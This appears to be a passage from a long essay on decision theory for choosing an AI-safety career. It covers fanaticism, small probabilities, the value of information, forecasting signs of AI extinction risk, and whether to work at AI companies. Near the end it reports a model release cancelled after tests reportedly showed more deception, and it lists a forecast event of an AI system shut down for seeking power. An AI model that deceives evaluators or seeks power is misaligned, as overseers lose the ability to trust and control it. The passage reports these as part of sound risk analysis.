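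The corrections overlap because each removes most of the same long future. Population decline alone would raise the cost from 12 cents to about $450. Higher background risk also raises the cost. If biological risk is 0.5 percent a century and the reduction lasts one century, a life-year costs $1,000 when the total risk is 20 percent and $50 when it is 1 percent. Arguing that humanity faces many grave dangers therefore weakens the case for reducing any one of them, unless those dangers are temporary.

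At a constant risk of 20 percent a century, the expected number of future lives falls from 10^14 to about 40 billion. The candidate's job would then save about 120,000 expected future lives instead of 300 million. That is still five times the benefit to people alive today, so the corrections don't make her job pointless. But ordinary good deeds could do a comparable amount of good.

### If the danger passes

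The main reply is that the risk may be high now and very low later. Toby Ord and others think humanity is in a *time of perils*, a dangerous period that will end if people survive it. If humanity survived this century, the risk then fell to 1 in a million per century, and the population stayed at 10 billion, the expected number of future lives would be about 10^16. If the risk fell only to 1 percent per century, the number would be about 10^12. Even a 1 percent chance that the risk falls to 1 in a million contributes 10^14 expected lives from that possibility alone.

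Thorstad thinks people often overlook how much of the case depends on this hypothesis. To keep the risk so low, every generation would have to make sacrifices for people it will never meet, and no generation could punish a later one for being careless. A supporter could answer that some persistent states, such as a stable world order enforced by advanced AI, wouldn't need each generation to cooperate. That might be true, but nobody has observed such a state, so the estimated number of future lives again depends on a credence that little evidence supports.

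The same happens with population. If people settle the galaxy, the number of future lives could reach 10^36 on one of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates. Someone who gives this only a one-in-a-trillion chance still gets 10^24 expected lives from it. The expected values therefore remain enormous after the corrections, but they come from unlikely futures, and the candidate has to decide whether such futures should guide her at all.

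### A tiny chance against a sure thing

Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* starts with a choice between two charities. Charity A saves one life for certain, and Charity B has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000. Many people would choose B, which saves ten lives in expectation. But Charity Z, which has a 1 in 10^26 chance of saving 10^27 people, also saves ten in expectation. Anyone who maximises expected lives must therefore choose Z over A and let one person die, even though Z will almost certainly save no one.

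*Fanaticism* is the view that any sure good is worse than a tiny chance of a large enough good. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), and show that it is hard to avoid. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has given up a year of life for a less than 1 in 10^21 chance of getting anything.

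There are only three ways to respond. A reckless person accepts that the last ticket is better than the first. A timid person at some point refuses to accept a slightly lower chance of winning, however much the prize increases. Someone who rejects *transitivity* says that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas find all of these hard to accept. To illustrate the problem with timidity, they describe a mechanism that has a 10 percent chance of being activated, in which case it saves 1,000 people. An engineer redesigns it so that, when activated, it saves 10,000 people 99 percent of the time and 999 otherwise, which is surely an improvement. After a thousand such changes, the mechanism has a 9.9 percent chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves no one. A timid person may have to say that this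 is no better than the original, even though every change made it better.

Recklessness causes problems when infinite goods are possible. A reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite good, however remote, to any finite good, so the candidate might have to choose her job by its effect on the odds of eternal life. Recklessness is also hard to avoid, because if she is unsure which theory of value is right and weighs the theories by expected utility, any credence in a reckless theory makes her reckless too. Beckstead and Thomas say less about giving up transitivity, which has a large literature of its own, but they aren't inclined to do so.

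### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts the reckless verdict in *In defence of fanaticism*, that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit can be better than a sure benefit, because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Suppose someone would rather save 1,000 lives for certain than take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of people, however large. If she would give up saving one life for such a chance, her choice depends on the scale of the payoffs, although multiplying them all by 1,000 changes neither their proportions nor the odds. If she wouldn't give up even the smallest sure benefit, then somewhere between certainty and one in a billion, she must prefer a trivial benefit at one probability to an enormous benefit at a very slightly lower probability.

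His stronger arguments concern events that nobody can now affect. One way to avoid fanaticism is to assume a limit on how much value the world can contain. But how close the world is to that limit depends on how much good has already happened, so the candidate might have to study how good life was in ancient Egypt before choosing a job.

A related argument uses *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some. The example below follows Kosonen's version, with smaller numbers. One option creates one happy life for certain, and the other has a 40 percent chance of creating four. A distant planet that nobody here can affect contains between zero and three happy lives, and the gamble succeeds exactly when it contains none.

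| Happy lives | 40 percent | 20 percent | 20 percent | 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total with the sure life | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the gamble | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With the gamble, the chance of at least two happy lives in total is 80 percent instead of 60, and the chance of four is 40 percent instead of 20, so the gamble dominates. With a longer list of possibilities for the planet, the gamble can still dominate when the chance of winning is as small as we like. So anyone who accepts stochastic dominance, and thinks that uncertainty about an unreachable planet shouldn't affect a choice here, has to accept fanaticism.

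Kosonen warns that these two principles contradict each other when extended to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, which casts doubt on the argument. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson has since defended the Egyptian version against similar objections by Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell. The arguments show that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome implications, but someone who finds Charity Z absurd could reasonably accept them.

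### Ignoring or reweighting small chances

The most direct way to avoid the conclusion is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as Monton (2019) proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

Beckstead and Thomas object that the result depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. "Ten years of happy life" may have a probability of one half, but every detailed way of living those years has a tiny probability, and nobody can ignore them all. They propose ignoring only the best and worst extremes of each option, except to break ties. According to Cibinel (2023), any precise procedure of this kind still produces either fanatical verdicts or circular preferences.

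Kosonen has objected in other work that people who ignore small chances can also be exploited over time. Suppose someone who uses Buffon's threshold has a 1 in 100 chance of receiving a ticket that would give a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a billion people. The overall chance is 1 in 100,000, so she ignores it and pays a small fee to replace the ticket with one that would save a single life for certain. If she then receives the new ticket, switching back would give her a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a billion people. That is above her threshold, so she pays a second fee and ends up with the original ticket, which she could have had without paying either fee.

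Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* allows people to dislike risk without ignoring any possible outcome. It replaces the probability of doing at least a certain amount of good with a weight that depends on the person's attitude to risk. If the weight is the probability squared, Charity B's 1 percent chance gets a weight of 1 in 10,000. Charity B is then worth a tenth of a life, and Charity A is the better choice. But if Charity B could save 100,000 people, it would be worth ten lives and would again be better than Charity A. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, a large enough benefit can always make up for the lower weight unless there is an upper limit on its value. Buchak's theory makes cautious choices reasonable in ordinary cases, but it doesn't solve the problem of Charity Z.

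### What background uncertainty can settle

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, tries to explain why people should usually follow expected value but may refuse the most extreme gambles. He requires them only to reject options that are stochastically dominated. Taken alone, this rule doesn't decide between saving one life for certain and a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives, because neither option dominates the other. But people who care about the total amount of good in the world are very uncertain about how much of it there is, whatever they do. Including this background uncertainty makes many gambles with a higher expected value dominant.

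In this example, the gamble dominates if, everywhere on the scale of possible background totals, each unit contains at most 1 percent of the probability in the 1,000-unit stretch that ends with it. This condition holds if the uncertainty is wide enough and its tails thin out slowly enough. A bell curve fails the condition however wide it is, because its tails thin out too fast. Charity Z would dominate Charity A only if the uncertainty spread over something like 10^26 lives, so Tarsney can say that people may turn Charity Z down.

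The candidate's job needs much less uncertainty to dominate. The job can be treated as a 3 in a million chance of saving 8 billion people, and the alternative as saving 1,000 people for certain. If the tails thin out exponentially, a typical spread of about 350 million lives is enough for the job to dominate. Someone who is unsure whether there is life in other galaxies has more uncertainty than that.

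It is odd that ignorance about other galaxies could oblige someone to take a job. Tarsney also assumes that people have precise probabilities, but the candidate doesn't know whether the job reduces the risk (view A) or increases it (view B). She would have to settle that before his argument could give her a reason not to let her small chance of success rule out the job.

### One career among a thousand

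A chance of 3 in a million is far larger than the chances in these puzzles. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people routinely guard against dangers about this unlikely. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and pilots still plan for a failure before every take-off. The essay suggests that nobody should dismiss a chance of one in a million or more just because it is small. A commenter adds that even a much smaller chance can deserve attention if good evidence supports it, as astronomical records do for asteroids. The candidate's figure is above one in a million, but the evidence for it is weak because it comes from multiplying guesses. After the correction for noise in an earlier section, it was only 0.3 in a million.

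She could also point out that she isn't acting alone. If a thousand people each cut the risk by 3 in a million, together they lower it by 0.3 percentage points, say from 5 percent to 4.7. In expectation, that saves 24 million of the people alive today. If each of them applied Buffon's threshold to their own effect, none of them would act and the world would lose the whole benefit. Kosonen argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that the case for longtermism can hold even if people ignore small probabilities.

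Monton defends ignoring very small probabilities partly on the ground that people live only once, so a long shot may never succeed for them. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in moral choices, because many people's decisions shape the world and some of their long shots can succeed. Zhao makes a similar argument in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* by treating each choice as part of a whole series of decisions. He argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want every choice in the series to maximise expected value.

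The group's odds are therefore a good reason not to dismiss a small effect, but they don't measure the candidate's own effect. If she turns the job down, the other 999 people can still take theirs, so her decision changes the risk by 3 in a million rather than the group's 0.3 percentage points. Even that estimate may be too high if she joins the field late.

A group also multiplies the effect of any mistake its members share. Suppose the speed-up figure is 12 in a million instead of 4. With a 0.5 chance of getting in, each candidate then adds an expected 6 in a million to the risk and removes 5, so a thousand candidates raise it by 0.1 percentage points. Random errors about individual people would mostly average out, but an error about what such jobs do would affect everyone in the group. The most extreme gambles also remain very unlikely to succeed, however many people take them. If all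 8 billion people on Earth separately took Charity Z's bet, the chance that even one of them succeeded would still be less than 1 in 10^16.

I don't think most careers in this field are fanatical if the case for them depends on people alive today or on a future of ordinary length. A career is fanatical when it looks better than the alternatives only because of a remote chance of 10^36 lives.

### Wanting to make the difference oneself

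Someone may accept all this and still not want to spend forty years on work that will almost certainly change nothing. Researchers at Rethink Priorities have studied this attitude, which they call *difference-making risk aversion*. A person with this attitude is averse to risk in how much good their own action does, rather than in how well the world goes.

These two kinds of caution can lead to opposite choices. This example uses the squared weights again and counts only the 8 billion people alive today. If the candidate is cautious about how the world goes, raising humanity's chance of survival from 95 percent to 95.0003 percent increases the weight on survival by 5.7 in a million, so the job is worth nearly twice as much to her as to someone neutral about risk. If she is cautious about her own difference, her 3 in a million chance gets a weight of 9 in a trillion, so the job is worth less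 than a tenth of a life to her and she would rather save one person for certain.

The wish to make a difference is understandable, but it can conflict with the interests of the people she wants to help. Suppose a fair coin determines how many people a rescue team saves:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Saved if she stays out | 10 | 0 |
| Saved if she steps in | 1 | 11 |
| Her difference | −9 | +11 |

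Without her, the team has an even chance of saving 10 people or none. If she steps in, it has an even chance of saving 11 or 1, which is plainly better. But someone who minds losses much more than gains would stay out, because stepping in might mean that nine fewer people are saved. One defence of this attitude in *Concerns with difference-making risk aversion* is that the alternatives also have serious faults, since they lead either to fanaticism or to choices that depend on the welfare of people nobody can affect. Even so, a candidate who turns the job down for this reason should say that she wants to see her work succeed, not that the job would do less good.

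### Double or nothing

Sam Bankman-Fried applied something close to pure risk neutrality in running FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he founded. He planned to give most of his fortune to effective altruist and longtermist causes. In a podcast interview in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying the only one. Bankman-Fried said that, with some caveats, he would play, and he defended playing repeatedly. FTX collapsed that November, owing its customers billions of dollars. A year later, a New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy after hearing evidence that he had used customers' deposits to fund investments, political donations and his trading firm, Alameda Research.

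The bankruptcy alone is weak evidence against risk neutrality, because someone who accepts a high chance of ruin for a small chance of an enormous gain should expect to be ruined. The odds in Cowen's game are more revealing. After ten rounds there is a 0.12 percent chance of having 1,024 Earths and a 99.88 percent chance of having none, yet the expected number of Earths has risen from 1 to 1.22. Bankman-Fried was defending the same kind of trade as the devil's, at worse odds. The argument that long shots are worthwhile over many tries doesn't support his position either, because a player who stakes everything each time can't play again after a loss. A foundation that practises hits-based giving, which means funding many long shots, can lose most of its bets and still continue.

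Even someone who maximises expected value would have had reasons to be more careful than Sam Bankman-Fried was with FTX. A person who is risk-neutral about good done can still be risk-averse about money, since the tenth billion dollars given to a small field probably achieves less than the first. The calculation also has to include the losses to customers and the damage to the causes he supported.

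The fraud is a separate matter from his appetite for risk, since a cautious founder can also steal. Customers had deposited their money to trade with and had not agreed to let him gamble it, so taking it would have been wrong even if every bet had paid off. But his reasoning may have made the fraud easier to excuse. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and testified against him after pleading guilty, said he didn't think rules against lying and stealing could be justified on utilitarian grounds. If she was right, his mistake was to let a large enough expected gain override any rule, and being more cautious would not have corrected it.

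## Testing a choice before and after committing to it

The decision rules all take the candidate's evidence as fixed. She can often collect more before she chooses and after she starts work, but testing takes time she could spend on the job. The *value of information* is how much the expected result of a decision improves when someone learns something before making it.

### What finding out is worth

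Suppose the candidate has narrowed her choice to the company role and the policy job, and thinks views A and B each have a 50% chance of being right. The figures are the invented ones used earlier, measured in millionths of risk removed.

| Option | View A | View B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company role | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Policy job | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| The better job, once she knows which view is true | 3 | 0.5 | 1.75 |

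With no further information, she should take the company role, which is worth 1 on average. If she could first learn which view is true, she would take the company role on view A and the policy job on view B, for an average of 1.75. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.75. If she learns that view B is true, she will take a job worth only 0.5, which is less than she originally expected, but learning this will still have helped her because the company role would have done harm.

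Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose she has one that is right 80 percent of the time, whichever view is true. If the result favours view A, her probability for A rises to 0.8 and the company role is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2. If it favours view B, her probability for A falls to 0.2. The company role is then worth −0.2 and the policy job 0.6, so she takes the policy job. The two results are equally likely, so she can expect 1.4, which is 0.4 more than she could without the test.

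A test is useful to her only if its result could change her decision. The company role is the better choice unless her probability for view A falls below about 0.43. If the test were right only 55 percent of the time, even a result in favour of view B would lower that probability only to 0.45, and she would still take the company role.

### What a test can reach

The candidate can't learn from a trial period which view is true, because the views differ over how much danger faster AI progress adds. She can test the early steps between her work and its long-run effects: whether she is good at the work, whether managers act on what safety staff tell them, and whether the company keeps its promises when doing so hurts its business. A few months inside the company could teach her a lot about these steps, but almost nothing about whether a change in its practices makes a catastrophe less likely.

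Near links can still determine which job is better. The value of 1 for the company role assumes that she has a 0.1 chance of changing company practice. If that chance is below 0.095, the policy job is better at even odds between the views. Suppose she thinks her true chance is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.05. The company role is worth 3.5 in the first case and −1.5 in the second, where the policy job would be better because it is worth 0.75. Finding out her true chance before choosing would raise her expected result from 1 to about 2.1, a larger gain than she would get from knowing which view is true. She won't find out for certain, because a handful of former employees is too small a sample to distinguish a 5 percent rate from a 15 percent rate, but even partial evidence on this link could be worth several weeks of her time.

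### Trials, predictions and conditions for leaving

It makes sense to start with the least demanding test that could change the decision. The candidate could talk to people who have left the company, then do a short paid project for a safety team, and only then consider a permanent job. The MATS data described earlier give this order some support, because past work of the same kind seemed to predict later work best, and a short project produces such work. The project won't show her how the company responds to an objection that would delay a profitable product.

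Before each stage, she should write down what she expects to happen, with a date and a probability. She might give a 60 percent chance that, within a year, another team will be using a test she designed. A private hope that the job will "go well" is hard to score, like the old forecasts Muehlhauser tried to check.

Experimental evidence suggests that people are poor at predicting their own choices. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, invited people who were struggling with a decision to settle it by tossing a coin on a website, which recorded 22,511 usable tosses. He asked them beforehand how likely they were to make the change they were considering, and surveyed them again two months later. Among those who had been certain they would make the change, only about 80 percent had done so if the coin came up heads (for change), and fewer than half if it came up tails. A candidate who feels sure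 that she would resign if the company broke a promise should therefore not rely on that feeling.

She can instead set her conditions for leaving before she starts, while she has no salary to lose and no colleagues to disappoint. Someone else should be able to check whether they have been met. For example, she might decide to leave if no team has adopted any of her proposals within two years, or if the company releases a model over the safety team's written objection. In the earlier calculation, the value of the test falls from 0.4 to 0.2 if, half the time that it favours view B, she takes the company role anyway out of habit or loyalty. Kahneman's textbook team carried on even after hearing how badly similar teams had done.

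Levitt's main result is an estimate of how making a change affects people's happiness. For important decisions, such as leaving a job or a partner, getting heads made people 11 percentage points more likely to make the change, and those who got heads were happier six months later. Dividing the difference in happiness by the difference in the share who changed gives the effect on people who changed because of the coin, a gain of about 2.2 points on a ten-point scale. For people thinking of quitting a job, the estimated gain was 5.2 points, but the standard error was 2.3, so the true figure could be anywhere from under 1 to nearly 10. After two months, there was no clear gain from quitting.

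Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. On that basis, 80,000 Hours' *Randomised experiment* advises that people who are genuinely unsure whether to quit probably should. This advice goes too far for the candidate's purposes. Levitt measured people's own happiness and not their effect on anyone else, and most of his volunteers were fans of his work who liked the idea of tossing a coin. The advice would also apply equally to leaving her present career for the company and to leaving the company later. The experiment does support the weaker claim that reluctance to leave is not much of a reason to stay. If she meets one of her conditions for leaving, she should set it aside only if she has new evidence.

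Somebody with no stake in the result should review her predictions and decide whether she has met the conditions. That rules out her manager and anyone who recommended the job to her. Levitt's data give only suggestive support for using an outside reviewer. Participants could name a friend for him to survey, and the coin changed behaviour by 31 percentage points among those who did, compared with 21 among the rest, but people who named a friend may have been more committed from the start. In an earlier version of the paper, Levitt (2016) found that friends' ratings of how much happier participants were after a change were similar to participants' own ratings. He acknowledges that participants may have misled their friends too, so a reviewer should look at what the candidate has produced as well as listen to her account of it.

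### Early signs of a distant outcome

No trial can test the far links, but events over the next few years could still be evidence about them. In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for events that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A *conditional tree* starts from someone's present probability, branches according to whether each event happens, and ends with a revised probability on every branch. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 precise questions. They then asked eight superforecasters and eleven experts who were worried about AI to assess a shortlist. Each person estimated how likely an event was and what probability they would give to extinction if it happened.

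An event is a useful sign if it has a real chance of happening and would change people's estimates a lot. The researchers' score combines the two. It uses a standard measure of how uncertain someone is about a yes-or-no question to which they give probability *p*:

H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

This is zero when the person is certain and highest when *p* is one half. The score is the percentage of their uncertainty about extinction that they expect to lose by learning whether the event happened.

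Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent. They think a certain warning sign has a 20 percent chance of appearing, and they would raise their estimate to 10 percent if it did. They must then lower their estimate to 3.75 percent if it doesn't appear, so that the two estimates, weighted by probability, average 5 percent. Their uncertainty is 0.199 now and will average 0.193 once they know whether the sign appeared. The sign therefore scores only about 3 percent, even though seeing it would double their estimate.

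The real scores were mostly low too. The table gives some of the highest.

| Event | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 2030 | 3.6 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6 percent | 3.0 percent |
| AI kills over a million people unintentionally, and the world's response achieves little | 2050 | 6.3 percent | Not asked |
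| Spending on AI is high, but safety remains hard and neglected | 2070 | 0.5 percent | 10.2 percent |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4 percent | 14.7 percent |

The experts' two best questions may not be settled until 2070, which is too late for anyone choosing a job now. Of the questions that resolve by 2030, the best one would remove less than 4 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty, and that figure depends heavily on one person. This superforecaster gave the event a 0.5 percent chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened, which gave the question a score of 25 percent. Only four to six experts answered each question, and none of the differences between questions within either group was statistically significant. The shortlist may also have left out better questions, because one that the researchers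 picked at random from the lower half of the early rankings came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

Still, the method's questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative to superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. Several events together can also be informative when each one alone is not. Superforecasters considered every combination of four events and said that the risk would be 10.7 times as high if all four happened and 0.3 times as high if none did. The forecasting site Metaculus includes four of the study's most informative questions in its public series *Conditional Trees* (2024), so the candidate can follow them without running her own study.

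She should expect other people to draw different conclusions from the same events. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a related project by the same institute, sceptics were unmoved by theoretical arguments but would change their minds after real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The worried group would worry somewhat less if years passed without any. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* adds that people who disagree often think about the world in different categories, so a shared list of questions can miss what matters to each of them. The scores also measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will. Two of the seven superforecasters who took part in a later round had roughly quadrupled their estimates in under a year, perhaps because of intervening events or because the exercise made them think harder.

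A question can score highly and still not help someone choose a job. If a disaster caused by AI is equally likely on views A and B, seeing one could greatly change the candidate's estimate of extinction risk without helping her decide which job to take. She would learn more about that by watching whether rival companies cut their own safety testing when her company releases a new model. Suppose she thinks this has a 60 percent chance on view B and a 30 percent chance on view A. Seeing it would lower her probability for view A from 50 to 33 percent, and she would take the policy job. Watching for this sign before she chooses is worth 0.15, if doing so has no drawbacks. However, the 60 and 30 percent are guesses, so she has only replaced a guess about which view is right with a guess about how likely the sign is on each view.

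### How AI timelines change the price of waiting

Watching for signs takes time, and the candidate may not have much. In his interview with Qureshi, Todd describes three scenarios for when AI will outperform people at most tasks, ranging from arrival by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He doesn't think everyone should plan for the earliest date. A senior government official has far more influence today than a new graduate, so the best time to act depends on a person's career stage as well as the urgency of the risk.

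A simple model shows how much the candidate loses by waiting. Suppose her work counts equally in every year until AI reaches that point and not at all afterwards, and that she spends a year on the 80 percent test before taking either job. The dates are invented and are not Todd's.

| Years until AI outperforms people at most tasks | Working time lost to the test | Expected value if she tests first |
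|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 percent | 0.7 |
| 3.5 | 29 percent | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10 percent | 1.26 |
| 30 | 3 percent | 1.35 |

Taking the company role immediately is worth 1, so testing first is worthwhile only if she has more than three and a half years. If she thinks 2, 10 and 30 years are equally likely, with the same amount at stake in each case, testing first is worth 1.1 on average, which is still slightly better.

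When timelines are short, it makes sense to choose a quicker test rather than skip testing. With two years left, a two-month test takes only 8 percent of her working time and is worth doing if it gives the right answer more than about 62 percent of the time. Changing jobs afterwards needn't take long either, since Todd says that people can move into many roles related to AI risk within a couple of months, even without a background in the field.

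She could also test her choice on the job. If she has two years, takes the company role now and gets the same 80 percent evidence during the first year, she can expect 1.2 in total, which is better than waiting or never checking. But this works only if she does leave when the evidence favours the policy job, so she needs to set her conditions for leaving in advance.

The model is least accurate for people whose influence is growing. A graduate probably achieves less in her first year than in her tenth, so she loses less by spending the first year on tests than the table indicates, provided that she has ten years to work. An official who already drafts policy on AI would lose more by stepping away for a year.

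### When learning seems to make things worse

In all these calculations, the candidate has a single probability for each view. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone like her. If she learns first, she can choose the best option for each possible result, and on average those choices are at least as good as any one option chosen in advance. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends this kind of theorem to uncertain evidence, which might include a rumour about why a company delayed a release.

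Good's theorem doesn't carry over to people with imprecise credences. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, describe two urns with ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and then draws a marble from it, so the chance of black is exactly one half. A bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white is therefore worth 1.

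Suppose the person offered the bet learns which urn the coin selected. She has no idea how many black marbles are in it, so her probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. If she follows maximin, she will refuse the bet and get nothing. She knows beforehand that this will happen whichever urn it is, so she would pay almost 1 to avoid finding out. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) discusses this effect, called *dilation*, in which new evidence makes someone's probabilities less precise whatever the evidence turns out to be.

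The candidate could face the same problem. Suppose the company will assign her by lot to one of two teams. She knows that working on one would reduce the risk by 3 in a million and working on the other would increase it by 1 in a million, but she has no idea which is which. Before the draw, the role is worth exactly 1. Once she hears the name of her team, it could be worth anything from −1 to 3, so under maximin she should take the policy job instead.

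Bradley and Steele respond by preferring rules that never require people to avoid free evidence. Maximality meets this standard but still permits people to avoid the evidence, so a candidate who follows it does not have to investigate before she takes a job.

*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a forum comment on DiGiovanni's series, argues that basic learning must be worthwhile. The commenter accepts that dilation happens and that gaining knowledge usually takes resources, but finds it absurd that people could be clueless even about whether to try to become less clueless. DiGiovanni's view is that thinking about a problem might change which plans come to mind later, and so lead someone to attempt something worse than they otherwise would have. The commenter replies that learning can go wrong in any field, and asks what makes impartial altruism so different that learning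 is no longer better than doing nothing.

That reply rests on intuition. It is most convincing for near links, where people have often seen that learning more leads to better decisions. DiGiovanni can fairly ask for evidence that the same is true for total long-run consequences.

In the urn and team examples, the trouble comes from a fact whose meaning is unknown. The candidate can avoid some of it by deciding what a result would mean before she sees it. Suppose her probability for view A ranges from 0.3 to 0.8, and she is confident that rivals are twice as likely to cut their testing on view B as on view A. If she sees them cut it, her range drops to between 0.18 and 0.67. Both ends fall, so the range can't spread in both directions as it does with the urns. But if she is very unsure how much more likely the cuts are on view B, or whether they are more likely at all, the range can widen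 again, and watching her company's rivals won't help her choose between the jobs.

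## Deciding whether to work at an AI company

The usual case for taking a safety role at an AI company has five premises:

1. The role itself reduces the risk of catastrophe.
2. The company is better for the world than whatever would replace it.
3. Any speed-up the role causes does less harm than the role does good.
4. The person keeps independent judgement while working there.
5. No job outside the company would do more good.

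The second premise matters more for some roles than for others. Someone who sells the company's products mainly helps it grow, so it matters a great deal whether the company is good for the world. This matters less for someone who protects its systems from theft. People in every role need independent judgement, because an employee who loses it won't notice when another premise stops being true.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
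|---|---|---|
| The role reduces risk | The company holds back a product because of its safety team's findings | Safety staff don't get the resources the company promised them |
| The company is better than its replacement | It keeps costly promises, and rivals copy its precautions | It drops promises once they become costly, and rivals speed up to match it |
| The speed-up is small | The company would have released the same models on the same dates | Safety work becomes a selling point or frees other staff to build stronger models |
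| The person stays independent | Current and former staff criticise the company openly | Former staff say they noticed their bias only after leaving |
| No outside job is better | Outsiders can't study the most capable models | Outsiders get the same access as employees |

### Role by role, or never

80,000 Hours judges each role separately. It favours technical safety research, some governance work, designing the rules for releasing new systems, and protecting model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. It thinks people can reduce risk in these roles even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. Most other jobs, from fundraising to research on more powerful models, mainly help the company move faster. 80,000 Hours advises against those unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders a great deal. It last updated this advice substantially in August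 2024, before most of the events discussed below.

Other people think nobody should take any of these jobs until someone knows how to make superhuman AI safe. On this view, the companies mainly produce research that brings such systems closer, and none has a workable plan for controlling them. Safety research done inside a company also tends to improve its products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made chatbots easier to control and much easier to sell. Staying inside to raise the alarm is a poor plan too, because companies may share the most important information only with senior staff, a whistleblower usually gets one chance, and there may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious.

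Joe Carlsmith accepts much of this argument, yet he joined Anthropic in November 2025. He gives AI a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and he says that a wiser world wouldn't allow anyone to try. But he expects other developers to continue if Anthropic stops, and he thinks a careful company can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying frontier models and setting standards for the industry.

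He and the people who reject all such jobs therefore disagree more about what would happen if careful people stayed away than about the danger. There is a strong reason to refuse if enough refusals would slow the companies down or help bring about a halt, but refusing achieves much less if less careful people would take the jobs instead.

Carlsmith also has doubts about his work on Claude's character. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey the principles they are given, which better principles would do little to prevent. He worries that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety, and that he might do more good elsewhere.

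### Whether safety staff can stop anything

OpenAI publicly committed 20 percent of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. In spring 2024 several senior members left, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. According to 80,000 Hours, the team reportedly never got access to the promised computing power. This is a reason for the invented candidate to lower her 0.1 chance of changing company practice, at least at OpenAI, because even a senior team with a public promise couldn't get what it needed.

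More encouraging evidence came in September 2026. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that OpenAI cancelled the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests. The head of safety systems reportedly said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception. A supporter can conclude that safety tests can stop a product. A critic can reply that OpenAI had already built the model, and that it released another, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day. To choose between these readings, the candidate would need to know who made the decision, how much money OpenAI expected to lose, and whether it would do the same when a rival was ahead.

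OpenAI also paused some of its training in August and September after security incidents. The pauses show that it will accept some delay, at least once something has gone wrong.

David Robinson objected to this pattern when he resigned from OpenAI shortly afterwards. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it decides whether a model is too risky to release. He argued that releasing systems and then fixing the problems makes periodic failures inevitable, and that these failures become more serious as the models improve. In a statement quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

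Robinson would count as a success in the candidate's base rate, because he helped write rules that the company adopted, which meets her definition of changing company practice. But he left convinced that the company's whole approach was unsafe. His experience is a reason to question the assumed 1-in-10,000 cut in risk, even if she is confident that the company would adopt her proposals.

### Whether the company is better than its replacement

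Carlsmith feels worse about a situation in which Anthropic didn't exist than about the present one. He adds that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be making a rival safer, and others might be doing research the whole field could use.

The best-documented benefit is Anthropic's influence on other companies. In 2023 the company published a responsible scaling policy, which ties precautions to how capable its models are. According to 80,000 Hours, this seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies over the following year.

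In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) describes as a promise to halt development if the company failed to control its models' risks. A critic can say that the promise lasted only until keeping it might have required a sacrifice. If rivals weaken their own policies in response, Anthropic will also have influenced them for the worse.

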